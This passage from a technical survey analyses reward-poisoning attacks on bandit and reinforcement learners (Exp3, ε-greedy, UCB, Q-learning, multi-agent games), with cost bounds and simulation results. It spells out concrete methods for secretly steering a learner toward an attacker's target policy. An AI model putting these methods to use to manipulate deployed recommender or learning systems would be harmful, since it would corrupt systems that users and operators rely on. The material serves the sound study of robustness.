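An altered reward can also fall outside the allowed range even when its mean stays inside. If the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, subtracting 0.3 from the first arm produces rewards of 0.7 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.4. Software that raises negative rewards to zero would change that mean to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which would reduce the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the limit on departures from 20,000 to 200,000. The attacker can avoid this by deleting each recorded purchase with probability 3/7, which keeps the mean at 0.4 and the expected change per pull at 0.3 but makes every reward 0 or 1.

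### What a regret bound guarantees at a given T

Even a bound that still holds under attack may be vacuous over a realistic number of rounds, as the UCRL2 bound is for a small MDP. An attacker who knows only regret's growth rate cannot tell whether the attack will work in the first million rounds.

Bounds also differ in whether they hold with high probability or in expectation. Suppose the learner's regret is at most 2,000 with probability 0.99. With a margin of 0.1, the learner makes at most 20,000 departures with that probability, but otherwise it could depart on all million rounds. The expected number of departures could therefore be as high as 29,800. If T grows while the failure probability stays at 0.01, this expectation may grow linearly, so a proof of sublinear expected cost has to let the failure probability shrink as T grows.

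A bound on expected regret has the opposite weakness, since it limits the average over many runs and an attacker may have only one. If the expected number of departures is at most 20,000, the chance of more than 200,000 can still be as high as 10%. Liu and Lai give a second version of their theorem for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − p, the attack loss is at most

[ R(T) + 2H² √( log(1/p) R(T) ) ] / (αΔmin).

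The second term in the brackets matters less as R(T) grows, but it can dominate at first. With 10 steps per episode, p = 0.01 and R(T) = 2,000, the term is about 19,200, so the guarantee for a single run is more than ten times weaker than the guarantee for the average.

### Attacks that change over time

Many attacks vary during training. The attacker may still be estimating the rewards, respond to what the learner has learned so far, or start after training has begun.

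Late arrival alone can invalidate the reduction. Suppose a learner picks the arm with the best average so far, apart from some occasional exploration, and has spent 500,000 honest rounds on the first arm. The attacker then starts to subtract 0.3 from that arm's rewards, which lowers their mean from 0.7 to 0.4. After n more pulls, the arm's average is

(350,000 + 0.4n) / (500,000 + n),

and this falls below 0.5 only when n exceeds 1,000,000. By then the attacker has subtracted 300,000.

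Ordinary regret does not register the learner's slowness. Over all 1.5 million rounds, the first arm's recorded rewards add up to 750,000, and the second arm would have earned the same. The learner therefore has no regret, although the second arm was better by 0.1 on each of the last million rounds. Dynamic regret does register it, because it compares the learner with the best policy of each episode:

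Dynamic regret = Σₖ [ V₁^{k,*}(s₁) − V₁^{k,πₖ}(s₁) ],

where the superscript k means that the values are those of the environment in episode k. In the example, with each round as an episode, it is 100,000.

How small dynamic regret can be depends on how much the environment changes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this by the variation budget, which adds up the differences between the environments of successive episodes. If the budget is B, no learner can guarantee dynamic regret of a lower order than B^(1/3) T^(2/3). The proof for linear bandits in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) splits the rounds into blocks, and its idea also works with two arms:

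1. At the start of each block of L rounds, the environment chooses afresh which arm is better, by a gap of about 1/√L.
2. The gap is too small for the learner to detect reliably within L rounds, so the learner loses on the order of L × 1/√L = √L per block.
3. There are T/L blocks, so the total loss is of order T/√L.
4. Each new choice changes the rewards by about 1/√L, so T/L blocks use up a budget of about T/L^(3/2). Setting this equal to B gives L = (T/B)^(2/3), and the loss becomes B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

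*Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) derives the same rate for MDPs. If B, the total change in the environment, grows in proportion to T, the rate is linear, so sublinear dynamic regret is only possible when B is o(T).

A small budget B does not guarantee that the learner adapts quickly. In the late-arrival example B is only 0.3, but the learner adapts very slowly because it never discards old data. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed RestartQ-UCB, a learner that discards its data on a schedule. Its dynamic regret is Õ((SAB)^(1/3) H T^(2/3)), close to the best possible. It would also follow a late attacker sooner, because it would soon discard the honest rewards.

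The constants are again large. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million steps and a leading constant of one, the bound reaches the maximum possible regret at B = 10. RestartQ-UCB also needs the variation budget in advance, and the basic learner in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) needs at least an upper bound on it. Someone who does not know the learner is under attack cannot supply either number. Mao and colleagues remove this requirement in a second algorithm, whose regret bound has an extra term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4).

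If the real environment is constant, all the variation comes from the attacker, so the assumption that the learner has sublinear dynamic regret is partly an assumption about the attack. Liu and Lai make this assumption for LCB-H, their attack on unknown environments. It may be reasonable when the attack changes slowly. For example, if an attacker bases each change on a running average of observed rewards between 0 and 1, the nth observation moves the average by at most 1/n, so the average moves by less than 15 in total over a million observations. But an attacker who alternates between subtracting 0.3 and 0.7 from the reward produces a variation of 0.4 per round, and no theorem can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret for every environment that varies this much.

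The alternating attack may still succeed, because the target arm is the best one in every round. The best policy in each round is then also the best fixed policy, so dynamic and ordinary regret are equal. The attack requires only that the learner's ordinary regret stay low when rewards vary arbitrarily.

Recent work has not replaced these arguments with a general theory of attacks in changing environments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) assume an environment that stays the same from one episode to the next. *Learning to Attack* (2026) models the attacker as a bandit learner whose environment changes because the victim keeps updating its policy. The attacker periodically refits her model of the victim, and these changes add to her own bound a term that grows with the number of attacks.

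### Learners with guarantees for arbitrary losses

Learners with the required guarantee exist for adversarial bandits, in which the losses may follow any sequence. This literature uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so lower is better. The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight. The most widely known algorithm, Exp3, picks each arm with probability proportional to the arm's weight. When an arm picked with probability π produces a loss ℓ, Exp3 multiplies that arm's weight by exp(−ηℓ/π), where η is a learning rate. Its regret is O(√T) for every sequence of losses that does not depend on the learner's choices.

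*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) presents an attack on any learner whose regret is at most MT^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The attacker needs to know α or an upper bound on it, but not the algorithm, the constant M, or the losses in advance. She must keep every altered loss between 0 and 1.

Before play begins, the attacker fixes a rule that assigns an altered loss to every arm in every round. The learner observes only the altered loss of the arm it picks, so it receives the same feedback as it would if the altered losses were real. The regret bound covers every loss sequence that does not depend on the learner's choices. The altered losses form such a sequence, so the reduction's premise holds even though the attack varies over time.

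In the easy case, the target's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ for some constant ρ > 0. The attacker sets every other arm's loss to 1 and leaves the target's loss unchanged. The margin is then at least ρ, and no change exceeds 1. By the reduction, the expected number of departures and the expected attack cost are both at most MT^α/ρ.

In the general case the target's own loss may be 1, and the attacker cannot make another arm look worse than that, so she has to lower the target's loss. Doing so on every round would normally make the total change to the losses grow linearly with the number of rounds. Ma and Zhou avoid this by shrinking the margin between the target's loss and the others over time. In round t the attacker lowers the target's loss to 1 − t^(−β) if it is above that level, and sets all other losses to 1, with β between 0 and 1 − α.

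Two quantities determine the cost:

- Every departure costs the learner at least T^(−β), the smallest margin in the whole run, so there are at most MT^(α+β) departures.
- The reductions of the target's loss add up to at most Σₜ t^(−β), which is about T^(1−β)/(1 − β).

A larger β makes the reductions smaller but allows more departures. The two exponents are equal when β = (1 − α)/2, and the number of departures and the attack cost are then both O(T^((1+α)/2)). For Exp3, where α = 1/2, the bound is T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 at T = 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

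The general attack has nearly as low an attack cost as the simple one if the target's loss is rarely close to the maximum. Ma and Zhou show that if this loss exceeds 1 − ρ on only τ rounds, the attack cost is at most ρ^(−1/β) + τ + MT^α/ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 1/4, the first term is only 16.

They simulated both attacks against Exp3 with two arms. The target arm's loss was 0.5 in the easy case and 1 in the hard case, and the other arm's loss was always 0. They used β = 1/4 in the hard case.

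| Rounds | Share of target pulls, easy case | Attack cost, easy case | Attack cost, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 2,840 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 18,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 114,000 |

The costs are clearly sublinear, but they grow somewhat faster than the theoretical rates. In the easy case, the last tenfold increase in T multiplied the cost by 3.95, whereas √T growth would give 3.16. In the hard case, it multiplied the cost by 6.2, compared with 5.6 for T^(3/4). A million rounds may be too few to reach the asymptotic rate.

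Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. If an attack succeeds against every learner with O(T^α) regret, it must change the losses by a total of Ω(T^α) against at least one of them. Their example is a deliberately slow version of Exp3 with learning rate η proportional to T^(−α). The target arm has a loss of 0.5 and the other arm has a loss of 0. Exp3 initially picks each arm with probability 1/2, and each unit of expected loss on the other arm lowers the expected probability of picking it by at most η. Lowering that probability to nearly zero therefore takes a total expected loss of about 1/(2η), which is of order T^α. The attacker must add all of this loss, because the arm's true loss is always 0.

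This lower bound matches the attack's upper bound in the easy case. In the general case the upper bound is T^((1+α)/2), and Ma and Zhou leave the gap between the two bounds as an open problem, although the abstract calls the attack asymptotically optimal without qualification. The lower bound also applies only to attacks that must work against every such learner, not to those designed for one algorithm.

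Low regret does not protect an adversarial bandit learner from this kind of steering. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1 − 1/√T. A learner that always picks the worse arm has a regret of only √T over T rounds, which Exp3's guarantee allows. A seller whose product is almost as good as a rival's could get every recommendation while the learner's regret stays sublinear.

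Ma and Zhou also tried the easy attack on ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to tolerate a fixed corruption budget. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and budgets of T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9, ExpRb pulled the target arm 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of the time. These results are consistent with ExpRb's guarantee, because the attacker exceeded the budget in each case. For the largest budget, about 251,000, the total corruption was 368,000.

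### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's environment changes because the others keep changing their policies. The usual model is a Markov game, an MDP in which m agents act simultaneously and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each agent i has low best-in-hindsight regret,

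Regretᵢ = max over π′ of Σₖ [ Vᵢ(π′, others' policies in episode k) − Vᵢ(all policies in episode k) ].

Agent i's regret is the most it could have gained by following one fixed policy π′ while the others behaved exactly as they did. The analysis assumes a sublinear bound R(T) on this regret in every Markov game with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacks depend only on the current state and actions and keep rewards in that range, so the poisoned game is also such a Markov game and the bound still holds.

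The attacker must also make the target policy the only one the agents can settle on. The target has to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone. But many algorithms only learn a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition that allows the agents' choices to be correlated and requires only that no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. The attacker therefore has to rule out other coarse correlated equilibria too, including approximate ones.

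Liu and Lai use two small games to show that changing only actions or only rewards is not always enough. In the first game, two agents each cooperate or defect and always receive the same reward: 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. No replacement action can produce less than 0.1, so the attacker cannot make the alternatives look worse than the target. She has to make joint defection look better by replacing it with other actions on a constant fraction of the steps, so the number of changed steps grows linearly with the total number of steps.

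The second game has two steps, and the attacker can change only rewards. If both agents defect at the first step, they each receive 0.2 and move with probability 0.9 to a poor state, where joint defection gives 0.1. Otherwise they move with probability 0.9 to a good state, where joint defection gives 0.9. The attacker's target is for both agents to defect everywhere. An agent that follows the target has an expected second-step reward of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whereas one that deviates only at the first step can expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Even if the attacker lowers the deviating agent's first reward to zero, deviating is worth 0.82 in total, and following the target is worth only 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38.

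The attacker would have to raise the target's rewards in every episode. Liu and Lai prove that the attack cost is linear even if she also adjusts the second-step rewards slightly. A single learner facing the same choice would resist for the same reason, so the difficulty does not really come from having two agents. An attacker who could set the rewards of off-target actions to −H would always succeed, but such rewards would be easy to detect and would fall outside the class of games for which the agents have a regret bound.

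An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can use a simple method called the mixed attack. Whenever an agent picks an off-target action, the attacker replaces it with that agent's target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. The environment therefore receives the target actions at every step, whatever the agents choose. An agent that picks its target action gets the reward for the target actions regardless of what the other agents choose, so each agent in effect faces its own stationary problem.

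Let R_min be the smallest mean reward that any agent receives under the target policy. Each departure costs an agent at least R_min of regret, so m agents depart at most mR(T)/R_min times in total. The attacker pays 1 for each changed action and at most 1 for the changed reward, which doubles the figure. Liu and Lai also give conditions under which the more limited attackers succeed, with higher bounds on the cost:

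| What the attacker changes | Main condition on the target policy | Bound on attack loss | Bound on attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | In every state, some joint action is worse for every agent by at least Δmin | 2m²R(T)/Δmin | 2m³R(T)/Δmin |
| Rewards only | The target's rewards are high enough to leave room for a penalty that outweighs any later gain by at least η | mR(T)/η | m²R(T)/η |
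| Both | The target's rewards are positive | mR(T)/R_min | 2mR(T)/R_min |

With two agents, R(T) = 2,000 and R_min = 0.1, as in both games, the mixed attack allows at most 40,000 departures from the target, and the attack cost is at most 80,000. The attacker does not need to know the rewards or the transition probabilities. But the bound becomes useless if the target gives some agent almost no reward in some state, which is likely when the attacker wants to harm that agent.

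Liu and Lai simulated the attacks on the two-step game for ten million episodes, with agents running the V-learning algorithm. When the target was to defect in every state, cost and loss grew sublinearly under the mixed attack but linearly under the action-only and reward-only attacks. When the target was to cooperate in the first and poor states and defect in the good state, all three attacks succeeded with sublinear cost.

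The learner's regret bound is less certain to hold when the attacker has a goal but does not yet know which target policy would achieve it. In Liu and Lai's attack for this case, the attacker controls all the actions for the first K^(2/3) of K episodes (about 46,000 if K is ten million), while the agents receive a reward of 1 whatever they do. The attacker then switches to the mixed attack. This changes the game the agents experience, so a regret bound for fixed games does not cover the whole run. Liu and Lai prove that cost and loss are O(K^(2/3)), but only for agents that use V-learning.

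## Guarantees against a learner the attacker knows

The oracle attack steers any no-regret learner, but it requires the attacker to know the true mean reward of every arm. Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the learner's algorithm does not need the true means. The attacker can compute the averages the learner has recorded, predict which arm it will choose, and alter rewards only as much as needed to keep the target arm ahead.

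### ε-greedy

An ε-greedy learner pulls a random arm with probability εₜ in round t, and the attacker cannot influence those pulls. At best, she can make the learner pull the target arm in every round without a random pull, which requires keeping the target's average reward the highest.

Jun and colleagues' attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, she subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's recorded average down to

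target's average − 2β(N), where β(N) = √[ (2σ²/N) log(π²KN²/3δ) ]

and N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. The quantity β is a confidence width. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's unaltered rewards stays within β of the arm's true mean for the whole run, where β depends on that arm's own number of pulls.

The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the target's average is β above its true mean when the attacker makes her change and later falls to β below it, a drop of 2β. The other arm's average doesn't change until the learner pulls that arm again, so the target stays ahead.

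For the two arms with means 0.7 and 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 2β is about 0.2 after 22 pulls of the target. If the target's average is then 0.5, the other arm's average may be at most 0.3. If that arm has a recorded average of 0.3 after four pulls and a fifth pull produces a reward of 0.7, the five rewards add up to 1.9. They may add up to only 1.5, so the attacker, who never uses the true means, subtracts 0.4 from the fifth reward. Half of this closes the gap between the arms, and the other half allows for the uncertainty about the target. The second half shrinks as the learner keeps pulling the target.

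The cost depends on how often the learner explores. With the usual schedule εₜ = cK/t, where c is a constant, each arm receives about c log T random pulls. Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total change is

O( (Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK √(log T) ),

ignoring log log factors, where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's. Even the oracle attack has to pay the first term. The second is the price of not knowing the means, and it grows more slowly. The attacker does not need to know εₜ, but she does need σ.

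The simulation in which the learner pulled the target 9,994 times out of 10,000 used εₜ = 1/t. The compulsory first pull and random exploration would together give the other arm about 5 pulls, so the 6 it received were close to the minimum. In runs of 100,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 trials, the attack cost grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap between the arms was larger.

### UCB

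UCB explores without any randomness, by adding a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N) to each arm's average, where N is now the number of pulls of that arm. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, so an average slightly below the target's will not keep the learner away for long. The attacker therefore adds a margin Δ₀ and holds the other arm's average at or below

target's average − 2β − Δ₀.

The learner returns to the arm only when its bonus exceeds Δ₀, and this can happen only while N is less than 9σ² log t / Δ₀². Allowing for the first pulls, Jun and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner pulls each off-target arm at most

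2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T

times. With two arms, Δ₀ = σ and T = 10,000,000, that is about 147 pulls. If the gap between the arms is 1 and σ is 0.1, their full bound on the attack cost comes to about 188, or less than 0.00002 per round.

Their simulation of the same length went better for the attacker than this calculation suggests. The learner pulled the target all but 2 times under attack, compared with 156 times without it. The attacker never alters the reward from an arm's first pull, so it needed to alter only one reward. The cost curves in the other simulations also show one large change near the start and slow growth afterwards.

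The best Δ₀ depends on T, as does the best margin for the oracle attack. It is of order σ√(log T) and reduces the attack cost to order Kσ√(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do as well.

### Reducing the cost to √log T

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) settled the question with a margin that grows each time the learner pulls an off-target arm. After the nth pull of such an arm, the attacker holds its average reward below the target's by 2β + 3σθⁿ, with θ = 1.1. An arm's bonus never exceeds 3σ√(log T) through round T, so once θⁿ = √(log T), the learner does not pull the arm again until after round T. This takes about log(√(log T)) / log θ pulls, which is of order log log T. On each pull, the attacker changes the reward by at most the gap plus an amount of order σ√(log T), so the total change is again of order √(log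 T), apart from log log factors.

The theorems give the following bounds for two arms with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Attack on UCB | Must the attacker know T? | Off-target pulls, T = 10⁷ | Attack cost, T = 10⁷ | Off-target pulls, T = 10¹⁴ | Attack cost, T = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, Δ₀ = σ | No | 147 | 188 | 292 | 360 |
| Jun and colleagues, Δ₀ = σ√(log T) | Yes | 11 | 21 | 11 | 23 |
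| Zuo, growing margin | No | 15 | 42 | 19 | 63 |

Zuo also describes a simpler attack for a known T, which explains the run with one altered reward. UCB first pulls every arm once. If the attacker lowers the off-target arm's first reward to slightly more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's average, the arm's bonus cannot make up the difference before round T. In the example, that difference is about 1.2, so the attacker subtracts about 2.2 once, plus a little for noise.

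This attack hardly depends on the exact value of T. After one pull with a shortfall of D, the learner returns to the arm when log t exceeds (D/3σ)². A shortfall of 1.2 keeps it away for ten million rounds, and a shortfall of 2.4 keeps it away for about 10²⁸ rounds. An attacker who does not know T can therefore assume a very large value and increase the shortfall by about 1.2. Zuo solved the harder problem of finding an attack that is valid for every T at once, but that result matters more for the theory than for its effect on a victim.

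The limit on rewards matters far more. All these attacks assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, σ can be as large as 1/2, and UCB's bonus after one pull is then about 6 at round ten million. No permitted reward is low enough to offset it. If the target arm's mean is 0.5, the attacker can make the other arm look at most 0.5 worse, and the learner keeps returning to that arm until it has pulled it about 145 times. This number is proportional to log T, so the advantage of the √(log T) attack disappears. Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a new analysis.

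### Exploration that the attacker can postpone

Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which the learner pulls the target. The target's total must then exceed the other arm's, although the other arm has a higher true mean and, having few pulls, a larger bonus. If the learner has pulled the other arm N times, the attacker must have lowered its average by at least about Δ + 0.5σ√(log T / N). Multiplying by N gives a total change of at least

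NΔ + 0.5σ√(N log T),

which is smallest at N = 1. The cost is therefore at least of order Δ + σ√(log T).

Zuo's lower bound for attacks on ε-greedy is of order Δ log T, though the proof is only a sketch. Random exploration sends the learner to the better arm about log T times, whatever the attacker does. Each visit adds a true reward that would raise the arm's average, so the attacker has to cancel an advantage of Δ every time. If the gap Δ is 1 and the learner makes log T such visits, the attacker's changes total about 16 over ten million rounds and 32 over 10¹⁴. Against UCB, the size of the single change is about 2.2 over ten million rounds and 2.7 over 10¹⁴.

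Attacking UCB takes less total change to the rewards than attacking ε-greedy, because UCB decides when to explore using averages that the attacker controls. One bad reward early on delays the next visit to the arm, perhaps for the whole run, and until that visit the learner gets no unaltered rewards from the arm to correct its average. An ε-greedy learner decides when to explore at random, regardless of past rewards.

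*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) extends the lower bounds to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm from a distribution based on past rewards and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It shows that an attack of order √(log T) works there too. Randomness alone therefore does not force the attacker to make a large attack, although the 2020 version of the paper had suggested that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that randomise. The attack probably works because bad rewards shift the distribution from which Thompson sampling draws, so the attacker can postpone its exploration as she can with UCB.

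### Q-learning: when small changes are enough

In an MDP, the learner's records are more complicated. After each step, a Q-learner corrects one entry of its table by the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ],

where α is the step size and δ now stands for the attacker's change to the reward. The two thresholds for Q-learning in the first section come from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Each change is again capped at Δ, and the attacker wants to minimise the number of steps on which the table prefers an off-target action in any state she cares about.

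The proof that small changes fail compares the victim with two imaginary learners that follow the same path, one receiving every reward plus Δ and the other every reward minus Δ. The victim's Q-table always lies between theirs. Adding Δ to every reward adds Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ) to every value, so the imaginary learners' tables converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q* − Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, the attacker can therefore change the difference between two entries by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). The first threshold, Δ₁, is the value of Δ at which this bound equals the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

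Zhang and colleagues add a second safety threshold for a particular target policy. Let G be the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best action the attacker would accept. If Δ is below

Δ₂ = G(1 − γ)/2,

the attacker cannot hold the target policy in every state, although the learner may not settle on the optimal policy either. In the five-state chain from the first section, Δ₂ equals Δ₁.

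To show that larger changes succeed, they build the table the attacker wants. They raise the target actions' entries in Q* by Δ/(1 + γ), lower the others by the same amount, and compute the rewards for which this new table would be correct. No reward changes by more than Δ. The target actions come out ahead if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds G, so the attack works whenever Δ is above

Δ₃ = G(1 + γ)/2.

The relative size of the undecided region between Δ₂ and Δ₃ depends only on the discount factor, because Δ₃/Δ₂ = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). This ratio is 19 for γ = 0.9, as in the chain, and 199 for γ = 0.99, so the two theorems leave most of the practical range undecided for a learner that plans far ahead.

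Both theorems also require step sizes that shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, but the experiments keep α fixed at 0.9. The attacks still succeeded at Δ = 0.1, below the threshold Δ₃ = 0.132, so exceeding Δ₃ is sufficient but not necessary for success.

### Attacks that read the Q-table

The attack behind Δ₃ is fixed, meaning that the change it makes depends only on the state and action. It can be very slow, because the learner has to visit every state many times before its table converges. In the chain, the target policy moves right everywhere except at the left-hand wall. A learner that already follows the target elsewhere reaches the wall only through a run of random moves to the left. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, each move left has probability 0.05. From the right-hand end, reaching a state two, three or four moves to the left takes 420, 8,040 and about 153,000 steps on average,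 so each extra state multiplies the wait by roughly 19.

An adaptive attacker also reads the table. Zhang and colleagues formulate her problem as an MDP of its own, whose state consists of the victim's state, action, next state, reward and current Q-table. They construct a Fast Adaptive Attack, which works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the states she cares about by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest.
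2. She sets rewards that make the learner prefer whatever action leads there. In the chain, she first teaches it to walk left.
3. Once the learner arrives, she sets rewards that put the target action at the top of the table for that state.
4. She moves on to the next state on the list and leaves the finished ones as they are.

At each step the attacker chooses the reward so that a single update gives the action just taken the rank she wants relative to the other actions. To move a table entry by x, she has to change the reward by x/α, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.9 the change is about 1.1x, but if she starts attacking late, when α has shrunk to 0.01, it is 100x.

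If the attacker may make changes as large as she needs, the expected number of steps on which the table departs from the target is at most

kSAH/(1 − ε) + [A/(1 − ε)] (A/ε)^k D,

where k is the number of states she cares about, H is the maximum episode length, and D is the longest expected travel time between two states for a learner that takes the best route with ε-greedy exploration. For fixed ε and A, this is polynomial in the number of states S when D and H are polynomial in S and k grows no faster than log S. The factor (A/ε)^k becomes large quickly. With two actions and ε = 0.1 it is 400 for two target states and 160,000 for four.

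The comparison with fixed attacks is therefore weaker than "polynomial against exponential" suggests. The polynomial bound covers only attackers who care about a few states. In the chain, the attacker cares about every state, so the theorem gives an exponential bound for the adaptive attack too. The exponential figure for fixed attacks is an upper bound, supported by the calculation for the chain, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove that every fixed attack is slow.

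The experiments support the claim better than the theorem does. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with Δ = 2. The number of off-target steps grew exponentially with chain length under the best fixed attack they found, but only linearly under the adaptive attack.

On the five-state chain, over 100,000 steps and 1,000 runs, the learner averaged 9,430 off-target steps under the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 and 30.4 under the adaptive attack with Δ = 1. This comparison overstates the benefit of reading the table, since the adaptive attacker could make changes five times as large. But larger changes helped the best fixed attack only a little, so most of the difference remains. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones.

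These counts don't measure how large the changes are. In the chain with Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack changes rewards by at least 0.01 per step even when the learner follows the target policy. The total change therefore grows linearly with T, so the attack would fail by Jun and colleagues' criterion.

### Computing the best attack

The attacker's MDP may have a better solution than the Fast Adaptive Attack. The Q-table takes continuous values, so Zhang and colleagues searched for one with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. When TD3 started from the Fast Adaptive Attack, it reduced the off-target steps on the five-state chain to 13. On a 10 × 10 grid with the longer of two target policies, it cut the time to success from about 1,000 steps to about 500. When TD3 started from scratch, it never achieved all the target actions in any of four experiments. Training ran for 5,000 episodes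 of 1,000 steps each, so the attacker needs an accurate copy of the victim to train against.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an attacker can exactly compute the best attack on a victim that follows a fixed policy. The attacker may alter the state and the victim's observation, action and reward, within limits set in advance. They split each time step into four moments, one for each kind of change, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far within the step. The result is an ordinary MDP, which they call the meta-MDP. Its optimal policy is the attacker's best strategy, whether the attacker wants to minimise the victim's reward or make the victim follow a target policy.

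The meta-MDP is small enough for standard planning methods. If the victim has 20 states, 5 actions and 2 possible rewards, and normally sees the true state, the meta-MDP has 20 + 400 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,420 states. In general, its size is polynomial in the size of the original problem if the rewards take finitely many values. An attacker who does not know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of observations.

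McMahan and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the victim has 20 steps to reach a goal and loses 20 points whenever it enters lava. Without an attack, the victim scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions of the grid. The best attack on the victim's perception reduced the score to −100, on the true state to 0, and on actions to −160. A victim that planned for the attack took a route between the two regions and still scored 3.

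A learner's policy changes during training because its choices depend on everything it has seen. McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to victims that use a finite amount of history, but the meta-MDP grows with the number of possible histories. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 rounds.

Knowing the algorithm can greatly shrink this number. UCB uses only each arm's number of pulls and average reward, which can take only 1,771 combinations after 20 rounds, so an attacker could plan exactly against it over a short horizon. Zhang and colleagues' attacker likewise uses the Q-table to summarize the learner's history.

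### The price of an imperfect forecast

The best attack also depends on data that have not yet arrived. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) bounds how much worse the attacker does when she has to estimate the distribution of those data than when she knows it. In this setting, the environment draws a data point at random at each step, the attacker may alter it, and the victim updates its model by a rule the attacker knows. The attacker tries to minimize both the size of each change and the distance between the victim's model and the one she wants. She estimates the distribution from the points seen so far, plans ahead as if the estimate were correct, makes the first planned change, and then plans again.

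Suppose the estimate differs from the true distribution by at most ε in total, the cost per step is at most C, and the attacker discounts future costs by γ. The best plan for the estimated distribution then costs at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²

more than the best plan for the true one. An error in the distribution distorts the forecast at every future step, and the distortions accumulate, which is where the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from. If there are finitely many possible data points, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations.

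The bound is loose at the discount factor they used, γ = 0.99. No strategy's total cost can exceed C/(1 − γ) = 100C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Even with only two possible data points, their theorem needs about 100,000 observations to guarantee an ε that small with 95% probability.

In practice the attacker needed far less. In a test on a clustering algorithm, the attack cost was 3,643 if the attacker did nothing, 3,372 if she minimised only the immediate cost, 1,265 if she planned ahead, and 1,256 if she could see all the future data. The planners made large changes early and small ones later, much like the attacker in the UCB simulations. On ten tasks with real data, planning did as well as seeing all the future data in all seven cases where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead.

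These tests attacked a classifier and a clustering algorithm, which received data that did not depend on their choices, whereas a reinforcement learner's choices determine what it sees next. The same kind of bound can hold for a reinforcement learner, but the attacker would have to estimate transitions and rewards for every state and action, including those the learner rarely tries.

### A learner slightly different from the model

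The theorems for UCB assume a bonus of exactly 3σ√(log t / N). Suppose the engineers double it to make the learner explore more. An attacker who relies on the single change of about 2.2 expects the learner to stay away for ten million rounds, but it returns after about 56. She can recover if she keeps watching and attacks again. Jun and colleagues' argument with Δ₀ = σ still holds for the doubled bonus, but the limit on off-target pulls rises from 147 to 582.

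For other differences between the assumed and actual learner, such as software that discards extreme rewards, the proof cannot be repaired. In Q-learning, an attacker who assumes a step size of 0.9 when the true value is 0.45 moves each Q-table entry only half as far as she intended. She may notice this if she can read the table, but the bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues trained the 13-step attack against one learner with one set of parameters, so its success is not evidence that it would work against other learners or parameters.

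## What an attacker must sample when the environment is unknown

An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learner can use estimates in place of the true values. She sees each reward before she alters it, so she collects data as the learner acts. From n observations with noise σ, she can estimate a mean reward to within roughly σ/√n. Because the estimate could be too high or too low, she changes rewards by enough to make the target look best in every environment that fits the data. Her changes are therefore larger than a white-box attacker's, and halving the excess takes about four times as many observations.

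The learner's actions determine what the attacker observes. A successful attack drives the learner away from off-target actions, so the attacker stops getting data about them.

### Bandits: overestimating the gap on purpose

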